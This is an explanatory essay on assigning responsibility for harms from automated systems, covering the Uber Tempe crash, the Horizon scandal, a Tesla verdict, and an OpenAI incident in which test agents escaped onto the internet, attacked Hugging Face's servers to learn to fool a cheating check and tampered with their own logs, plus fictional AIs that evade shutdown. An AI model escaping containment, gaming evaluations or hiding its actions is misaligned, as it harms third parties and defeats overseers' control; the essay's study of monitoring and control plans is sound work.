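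Uber's fault began earlier. The company knew that its prototype would make mistakes and relied on the operator to catch them, although people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and found that Uber had not adequately recognised or addressed this risk. Uber had also removed the second operator from each car. A camera recorded Vasquez on every trip, but managers rarely checked the recordings. She had never received a reprimand and had earned a reward for her performance in late 2017.

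The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, inadequate supervision of its operators and a failure to address their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

Criminal liability was spread less evenly. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced there was no basis for charging Uber. The following year prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and they charged no one else. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum.

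Elish's idea fits this case only in part. Vasquez could have prevented the crash by looking up, so the court did not punish her for something beyond her control. But people in her job predictably lapse in this way, and the managers who designed the job had months to address the problem. A person can therefore be at fault and still serve as a moral crumple zone, if other people escape blame because she takes it. An investigation should be able to find her at fault and still examine what those other people did.

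### The order of an investigation

Working in a fixed order can help investigators avoid blaming someone simply for being closest to the harm. They first preserve the records, then reconstruct what each party knew and could do at the time, and finally ask what would have happened if each had acted properly.

The first step is to preserve the records, because they disappear, sometimes through routine deletion. In the invoice case, the integrator originally deleted its logs after a week. The wholesaler should copy the agent's logs, the model version, the supplier record and the relevant emails before anyone restarts or repairs anything. Someone with no stake in the outcome should hold the copy.

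Separating learning from blaming helps with the second step. The NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and US law bars its reports as evidence in claims for damages. Witnesses have less reason to be guarded if an investigator's conclusions cannot be used to sue them. But victims may have to pay their own experts to establish much of the same history.

The third step applied to Tempe gives these results:

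| Party | Acting properly would have meant | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Watching the road | No crash, or a milder one |
| Uber's engineers | Braking hard as soon as the software predicted a collision | Impact at about 20 mph |
| Uber and Volvo | Finding a way to keep Volvo's emergency braking on | No crash in 17 of 20 simulations |
| Uber's managers | Checking the recordings and keeping a second operator | Probably an attentive operator |
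| Arizona | Asking for a plan to deal with inattentive operators before allowing tests | Unknown |
| Herzberg | Using the crosswalk 380 feet away | No crash |

Several parties could each have prevented the death, so the third step cannot identify a single culprit. It needs to be combined with each party's duties. Herzberg's choice contributed to the crash, but she mainly endangered herself, whereas Uber was testing an unfinished machine on people who had not agreed to take part.

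The same step can also wrongly clear everyone. Suppose the wholesaler's clerk never rang the supplier about its new bank details, and the operations director had let a fraudster change the phone number on file. If the clerk had rung that number, the fraudster would have answered. If the director had kept the correct number on file, the clerk still wouldn't have rung it. Each can truthfully say that their own failure made no difference. Investigators should therefore also ask what would have happened if both had acted properly. The real supplier would have answered and exposed the fraud.

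### Horizon and the reliable computer

An investigation can also fail because investigators trust a machine's output. Between 1999 and 2015, the British Post Office prosecuted about 700 people, most of them subpostmasters, who ran its local branches, for theft, fraud or false accounting. It did so largely because Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, showed money missing from their branches, though in many cases none was.

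Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, called it impractical for complex systems. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

A defendant can try to produce such evidence, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of Horizon's faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed the system for a £74,000 shortfall, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for records of its errors. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

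The presumption also leads a court to ask whether the software is generally reliable, when it should ask how often a shortfall like the one in the case turns out to be real. This matters because prosecutors bring cases only where the software shows money missing. In an invented example, there are 12,000 branches, and each year a bug creates a large false shortfall in six of them while someone steals a similar amount from another six. The software produces sound accounts for 99.95% of branches, so an expert could honestly call it reliable. But half of the large shortfalls are false, so a person whose branch shows one has a 50% chance of being innocent.

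A group of 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's faults or disclose them properly. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. The public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

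The subpostmasters fit Elish's description much better than Vasquez does. The Post Office treated them as liable for shortfalls they could not trace, in software they could not inspect or correct. Their convictions also protected Horizon's reputation, since each one seemed to confirm that the system's figures were right.

The old rule would be hard to apply to an AI agent, because nobody can show that every part of such a complicated system was working. A better rule would require whoever relies on the machine's record to hand over its error reports, its recent changes and the names of everyone who could alter the data. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases.

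### Three ways the law finds someone to pay

Civil courts mostly use one of three methods to decide who must compensate a victim.

**Negligence** depends on the defendant's conduct. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A claim can be brought against anyone involved, from the developer to the clerk's employer. Claims against the developer of a learning system are hard to prove, because the claimant must show what a careful developer would have done differently.

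Under **product liability**, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defect even if it was careful, so the victim does not have to reconstruct the company's internal decisions. The victim must still prove the defect, and courts have often been unsure whether software is a product.

Claimants tend to use several methods at once because they cannot predict which one a court will accept. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports that Florida's complaint about ChatGPT contains ten counts, including two of negligence, two of product liability and one of public nuisance.

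**Some statutes remove much of this uncertainty** by naming who will answer for a type of machine before it harms anyone, as the wholesaler did with its table. Three recent laws do this to different degrees.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in assigning responsibility, because it makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised self-driving car drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. A regulator can instead fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation. The person must still take over if the car gives them enough warning. A 2018 act requires the insurer to compensate victims first, then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

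The 2024 act would not have protected Vasquez, because it gives immunity to users of authorised cars and not to employees who supervise prototypes. It also depends on detailed regulations. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the whole system in place in the second half of 2027, with a permit scheme for pilot driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines software, including AI, as a product, which settles the argument over whether it counts as one. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier in ways that would have helped the subpostmasters. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence,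 and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, and a loss of money alone does not count. Even if the wholesaler were based in Paris, it could not use the directive to recover its £48,000, so its contracts still matter.

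California's law is the narrowest. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was partly at fault. The law does not assign liability to anyone, so courts must still determine it by looking at what people did.

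### Dividing $129 million

Civil courts can also divide responsibility between an inattentive driver and a company, which Arizona's prosecutors did not do. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was on the accelerator, and the car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. They had been standing next to the SUV.

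Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that it let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. Tesla blamed McGee alone, and argued that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put the victims' losses at $129 million and held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's bill was therefore

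0.33 × $129 million + $200 million = $42.57 million + $200 million = $242.57 million

McGee's share came to $86.43 million. He had already settled with the claimants, and Tesla did not have to cover his part.

Most of the money Tesla owed was punitive damages, which depended on how badly the jury thought it had behaved, so its percentage of responsibility for the crash had less effect on the total. If the jury had awarded the same punitive damages but held Tesla only 10% responsible, Tesla would still have owed $212.9 million. At 60%, it would have owed $277.4 million.

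The two sides had agreed before the trial to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, but they also disagreed about which compensatory figure to use. Tesla said the cap was three times its own share, or $127.7 million, which would have reduced its total to about $170 million. The claimants said it was three times the full $129 million, so the cap had no effect. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, left the $243 million verdict in place and refused Tesla a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

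The case depended partly on preserved records. Tesla had said it could not find a set of data the car recorded around the time of the crash, but an expert working for the claimants recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Without an expert, the jury might never have seen the data.

Like Vasquez, McGee trusted a system he was supposed to be supervising and looked away because of a phone. The jury could hold him mostly responsible and still make Tesla pay because it could divide fault by percentage, whereas a criminal court convicts or acquits each defendant separately. The percentages are rough, since no evidence could show that Tesla's share was 33% rather than 25%, and another jury might have chosen either.

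### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and there was no inattentive operator to blame. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had turned off many of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got onto it.

OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 messages. Roughly 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

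The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a check for cheating on their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Most of the agents had found a way to obtain the answers by cheating, but expected the scoring software to check how they had done it. OpenAI's version of the software did not contain this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

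OpenAI's own account of the weeks before the incident suggests that this was not a responsibility gap, even though nobody at the company told the agents to do it and perhaps nobody could have predicted the particular route they took.

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test and to the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
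- On 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service, and took it offline. The leaders handling the incident did not understand the significance of the messages.
- On 7 July the tests resumed.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day, and announced its involvement on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others.

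OpenAI also answers the investigator's third question. It already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but not in these tests. When it later ran its current monitor on the old records, it concluded that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate the monitor's performance, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. Even a weaker monitor might have been enough, though, given how long the activity lasted.

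The staff on call on 27 June could easily become a moral crumple zone, because their advice turned out to be badly wrong and is easy to find in the record. But OpenAI has since had to clarify who may stop a test and when staff must escalate a concern, which suggests that the rules were unclear at the time. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With that rule in June, they would not have had to guess whether the activity was serious enough to pause.

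METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Investigators could still reconstruct events because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their review is good evidence about why the agents behaved as they did, but it does not cover the decisions in May and June that matter most for deciding who is responsible. For information about those decisions, the public still depends mainly on OpenAI, which says it is continuing to review them.

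### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded more openness from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

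The state's case rests on two legal grounds, public nuisance and unfair competition. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Unfair competition covers unlawful and misleading business practices. Neither requires the state to prove that a particular product was defective or to calculate Hugging Face's losses.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. The office dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control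 of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports other alleged incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, a German website and Australian government sites. The state says agents in some cases accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the company answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

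OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published reports, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The first part of that reply is a weak defence. Other companies' agents have also escaped from tests, but a factory cannot usually excuse polluting a river by showing that its neighbours do it too. Those other escapes could still help OpenAI on the question of what precautions were reasonable in July 2026. They could also hurt its case, because it is harder to call a danger unforeseeable when the whole industry had identified it.

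Foreseeability is likely to be a central dispute. OpenAI has described the agents' conduct as dangerous actions "that no human directed". If Hugging Face sued for damages, Assembly Bill 316 would prevent OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence, but OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have foreseen this harm. The state would probably point to the warnings of May and June. If the court accepts that this general kind of harm was predictable, the state does not need to show that OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

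The court must also decide whether nuisance law covers software testing. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers. That ruling helps the state, which says OpenAI also knew about the risk. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance award against an opioid manufacturer and warned against extending nuisance law to products. California's courts do not have to follow Oklahoma's, and OpenAI's agents intruded on other people's property more directly than opioids do. OpenAI may also argue that it has already fixed the problem, so there is nothing left for a court to stop. The state says similar attacks have come to light since the one on Hugging Face and show a continuing threat.

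Some facts are in dispute as well. The state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's alert on 19 July started the inquiry, and its staff then contacted Hugging Face. The figure of 80 incidents also needs a definition of "incident", since an agent briefly reaching a forbidden web page is very different from hundreds of agents attacking a company.

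The size of any penalty is also uncertain. The state wants fines of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the total is $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person a company misled, and by that count a false assurance to a million users could cost $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it challenges, and it wants a court order changing how the company works. The order could require outside checks on OpenAI's tests, enforced by a judge. As of early December, the court had not ruled on any of these claims.

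## Using fiction to question a control plan

California's case against OpenAI will depend partly on what the company should have foreseen. Drills and incident reports help people foresee repeats of past failures. Fiction can suggest new ones, because a writer can change one design choice and imagine a resulting disaster without hurting anybody.

A story can give the people writing a control plan a question to investigate. Its plot is not evidence that a real system would fail in the same way, because the writer decides how the story ends.

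### Lost skills

In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food and conversation. When faults appear, they complain to a committee, which eventually admits that the repair apparatus itself needs repair. By then nobody knows how to repair it. Each worker understands one small part, and "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". When the Machine stops, the people who depend on it die.

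With its saved wage file, the wholesaler could get through one payday without its payment agent. Forster's story is a reason to ask who could run the payments by hand for a month, and who would notice if the agent's monitoring tools failed too. If a second AI model checks the first one's payments, someone needs to be able to tell when the second model has failed.

### Orders that nobody can recall

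In the 1964 film *Fail-Safe*, based on a novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, an equipment fault sends American bombers an order to attack Moscow. Once past a certain point, the crews must ignore any spoken order to turn back, because an enemy could imitate the president's voice. The lead pilot ignores radio pleas from the president and then from his own wife, as his training requires.

In *Dr. Strangelove*, released the same year, a deranged US general launches the bombers under a plan that lets a lower-ranking commander retaliate if an attack has destroyed Washington. The bombers' radios accept only messages with a code that he alone knows. After his death, an officer works out the code and recalls the bombers, but a missile has wrecked one bomber's radio.

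The general's authority had some basis in fact. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the nuclear analyst Blair (1993) wrote that US commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

In both films, a sensible protection against fake recall orders also blocks real ones. A control plan should therefore list everything that could make people or machines disregard a genuine order to stop. The wholesaler may have trained its staff to distrust urgent phone calls from directors, because the caller may be a fraudster. A clerk might then hang up on a real director who rings at night to halt payments. The training should limit that distrust to requests to release money.

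### Overrides that somebody removed

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which became a film in 1970, is about a computer that controls America's nuclear missiles. Its builders seal it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a connection. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. Nobody can switch Colossus off because nobody can get inside the mountain.

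The builders removed the override to keep out saboteurs. Boeing also had a technical reason for disabling the control-column override on the 737 MAX. The plan should state how, in an emergency, an authorised person gets past each protection against interference, such as backup power or a locked server room.

In "The Ultimate Computer", a 1968 episode of *Star Trek*, a computer called the M-5 takes control of a starship for a war game and destroys an uncrewed freighter. The captain wants to disconnect it, but its inventor, Richard Daystrom, defends it as though it were his child. The crew cut a circuit but find that the M-5 no longer uses it and has left a false signal running there. The M-5 then attacks four crewed ships as if the exercise were real.

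An organisation can ask who would lose most from a shutdown, and whether the shutdown depends on that person's agreement. The false signal is a reason to confirm from outside the system that it has stopped, as the wholesaler does with its bank's records. The ending is less useful, because the M-5 shuts itself down after the captain persuades it that it has committed murder, and no plan should rely on persuading a machine to stop.

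*WarGames* (1983) opens with US missile crews receiving a launch order in a drill they think is real. About a fifth do not turn their keys, so officials replace the crews with a computer. A teenage hacker then starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer tries to finish it with real missiles.

Every refusal in the drill counted as a failure because the drill included no false alarms, which a crew would have been right to refuse to act on. If the wholesaler's clerks delay a fifth of the agent's payments, the finance manager should find out how many of those payments were bad before she takes away the clerks' power to delay them.

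### Instructions that conflict

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. HAL reports a fault that does not exist, and the two astronauts who are awake discuss disconnecting HAL. It kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation. The survivor gets back inside the ship and disconnects HAL.

The common explanation for HAL's behaviour, that it had conflicting instructions, comes from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* and never appears in the film. In the novel, HAL's makers designed it to report the truth, but its superiors ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts.

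A payment agent could face a similar conflict on a smaller scale. The wholesaler tells it to answer suppliers' questions honestly and never to reveal a fraud investigation. A supplier under investigation then asks why its invoice is late. The agent might reveal the investigation or invent an excuse, so the wholesaler should instruct it to pass such questions to a person.

Someone can look for such conflicts by comparing the instructions two at a time. With n instructions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 instructions make 190 pairs. At two minutes each, that takes a little over six hours. This method will miss conflicts that arise only when three instructions apply at once, but it is quick enough to repeat whenever the instructions change.

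### What Reagan asked after *WarGames*

President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey replied that the problem was "much worse than you think". *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) traces the first presidential directive on computer security, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984, to Reagan's question.

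Experts had already warned of the danger the film showed. The computer scientist Willis Ware had described the danger of networked computers in 1967, with little effect. When the screenwriters asked him whether an outsider could dial into the military's computers, he said officers who wanted to work from home left a way in. Kaplan explains in *Dark Territory* that Vessey could answer Reagan quickly because he asked a Pentagon official who already knew how such intrusions worked.

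It is harder to say how much the film changed the directive. A note attached to the White House's September 1983 draft describes the project as a rewrite of a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The working group first met on 29 August, almost three months after Reagan's question. The note also says that including computers significantly changed the directive's scope. Any influence from the film most likely lies in that addition, though the note doesn't mention the film.

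Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters, told MEL Magazine in *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* that the filmmakers had wanted to make a different point, that humans should be kept in the loop for nuclear weapons. He recalled that the general in charge of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks, liked this message because there had been false alarms. A hacker who advised the filmmakers told the magazine that the resulting policies had put more humans in the loop. But the text of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), as Reagan signed it, does not support this claim, because it deals with interception and unauthorised access and contains no rule about who launches missiles.

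Congress later overrode the directive's plan to make the National Security Agency responsible for securing the nation's computers, including private ones. Legislators watched clips from *WarGames* while considering the first federal laws against hacking. The film therefore influenced computer security, but there is little sign that it changed human control of nuclear weapons. Reagan's former press aide Mark Weinberg doubts that any film changed the president's nuclear policy.

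### *Slaughterbots* at the weapons talks

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, produced the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to influence policy. Campaigners showed it during the UN weapons talks in Geneva that November. In the film, palm-sized drones recognise their victims' faces and kill them with small explosive charges. Unknown attackers use swarms of these drones against politicians and students.

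Paul Scharre objected that the film made mass attacks look more likely than they were, because governments could develop defences and keep terrorists from getting large numbers of such drones. Russell and his colleagues replied that defences were unproven and that mass production would make the weapons easy to obtain. The film gave campaigners a vivid example, but there is no good evidence that it changed any government's position.

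The drones in *Slaughterbots* work as their owners intend, so giving the owners an override would not help the victims. A control plan for such a weapon has to cover who can buy, copy or steal it.

The film also shows only one kind of autonomous weapon. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, observe that it is often unclear which technologies people mean by the term. Someone who pictures a drone hunting students may want very different rules from someone who pictures a ship's gun shooting down missiles.

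### Perimeter and the doomsday machine

*Dr. Strangelove* also features a Soviet doomsday machine that will cover the Earth in radioactive fallout if it detects a nuclear attack or if anyone tries to disarm it. People often compare it with Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", a system the Soviet Union later built. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, calls the two strikingly similar because both rely on networks of sensors to detect an attack.

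Blair based his 1993 account on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter, and US officials confirmed important details. The Soviet general staff first had to activate the system by sending part of the missiles' unlock codes to a radio station. Equipment there monitored contact with the general staff and could detect nearby nuclear explosions. If it lost contact and detected explosions, it would send a launch order to special rockets. These would fly over the missile fields and transmit the order directly to the missiles, bypassing the local crews.

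| Claim about Perimeter | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union built and tested it | Strong: US intelligence tracked a test on 13 November 1984 |
| Someone had to activate it first | Good: people who worked on it said so |
| People could refuse to launch | Disputed |
| It still works | A retired Russian general, Viktor Yesin, says so |
| It can now start a nuclear war with nobody involved | Rumour |

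The third claim matters most for human control. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. The journalist David Hoffman later described duty officers in a deep bunker who would make the final decision, and reported that Soviet leaders had rejected a fully automatic version. Even on Hoffman's account, the officers would have had little basis for refusing because, unlike Petrov, they would have been cut off from everyone who might know more.

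Perimeter also probably served a different purpose from the film's machine. The joke in *Dr. Strangelove* is that the Soviets have built a deterrent and not yet told anyone about it. A secret system cannot deter an enemy, but Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders that it would retaliate after their deaths, which gave them less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know and would rise in a crisis.

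In his statement, which the blog Russian Defense Policy translates, Yesin also doubted the system's value. He said that by the time it operated, Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike.

### Does science fiction shape opinion?

Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons sometimes say that films have frightened the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this idea in a 2018 study, which they summarise for the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and the rest answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

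Neither the label nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and this link was stronger when the film questions came first. When respondents explained their views in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons and few mentioned science fiction.

The study is good evidence against a large effect from the label or from a brief reminder. It is weaker evidence about films themselves, because seeing a list of titles is different from watching a film, and most Americans were familiar with the image of the killer robot long before the survey. Comparing two groups of 500 can also miss a shift of less than about six percentage points. The heavy viewers chose to watch science fiction, so they may have opposed the weapons for some other reason.

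Experiments with actual stories have found effects on other attitudes. Appel and colleagues found that people had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots after watching a full-length film with one in a main role. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found in three experiments that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics.

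Beliefs about autonomous weapons may affect public support for them more than films do. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Americans' support depended significantly on how error-prone they thought these weapons were compared with human-operated ones. Most such research covers a single, usually Western, country. Bode and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that little is known about how stories about weaponised AI influence different publics.

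### Where stories mislead

Stories need characters and a climax, so they usually feature one machine, one inventor and one switch. The astronaut who survives HAL disconnects it by pulling out its memory modules by hand. The wholesaler's agent depends on a model developer, an integrator and a bank, and no single person could dismantle it that way. Its failures will probably also have more mundane causes, as Knight Capital's did when a technician failed to update one of eight servers. A team with HAL in mind might spend its budget on an impressive stop button and leave the supplier record unprotected.

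Fiction also tends to give the machine a motive, such as fear or ambition, but a real AI agent can pay a fraudster without having either. Fiction's friendly machines can mislead readers too. Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) points out that popular culture is full of armed robots that audiences like, such as *Star Trek*'s Lieutenant Commander Data. Data can explain his decisions and accept responsibility for them, which no weapon on sale can do.

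A detailed plot can also seem more likely than it is, even though each extra mishap it requires makes it less likely, so films are a poor source of probabilities for a control plan.

Those are good objections to using fiction as a forecast, but they are weaker against using it as a source of questions. Checklists mostly record what their writers already thought of. The air force in *Fail-Safe* could have ticked a box marked "recall procedure" even though its pilots had orders to disbelieve the recall. Stories can also help people raise awkward subjects. A junior engineer may find it easier to ask whether the company has a Daystrom than to tell the head of the project that he is too attached to it.

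### An exercise for a trading desk

A bank's program is selling £480 million of shares for a pension fund over four hours, or £2 million a minute. It sends half the orders through a server in London and half through one in Frankfurt. The bank's traders, engineers and risk staff spend an hour discussing the question raised in *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*: what could prevent the system from acting on a genuine order to stop?

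They first find the point of no return, which here is a completed trade. Then they look for the bank's version of each obstacle in the films.

| In the films | At the bank | What the team finds |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots ignore a voice that could be fake | The servers require codes from two directors | Getting the second code takes six minutes, while the program sells another £12 million |
| One general knows the recall code | One administrator can reset a lost code | She has no deputy |
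| One bomber has a broken radio | The Frankfurt server can lose its link to London | It carries on selling £1 million a minute |

The two-director rule protects the bank from a forged stop order, but a needless stop would cost only about £20,000. If a genuine stop saves £1 million, the servers should accept any stop order that has more than about a 2% chance of being genuine (20,000/1,020,000). The air force had a better reason for its rule, since a forged recall could have lost it a war. The bank decides to let any trader on the desk stop the program with one code, but to require two directors to restart it. It also appoints a deputy for the administrator.

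To deal with the broken link, the team decides that London will send each server a "continue" message every five seconds. If a server receives no message for 15 seconds, it must stop sending orders and cancel those still waiting, which limits Frankfurt's further sales to about £250,000. (In Perimeter, by contrast, silence is a reason to launch.) The bank also asks the exchanges to cancel its waiting orders if they lose contact with a server, in case the server cannot do so itself.

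On a Saturday, an engineer connects both servers to a test exchange and unplugs Frankfurt's link without warning the traders. If the exchange records a new order from Frankfurt 20 seconds later, the stop has failed, regardless of the server's own log.
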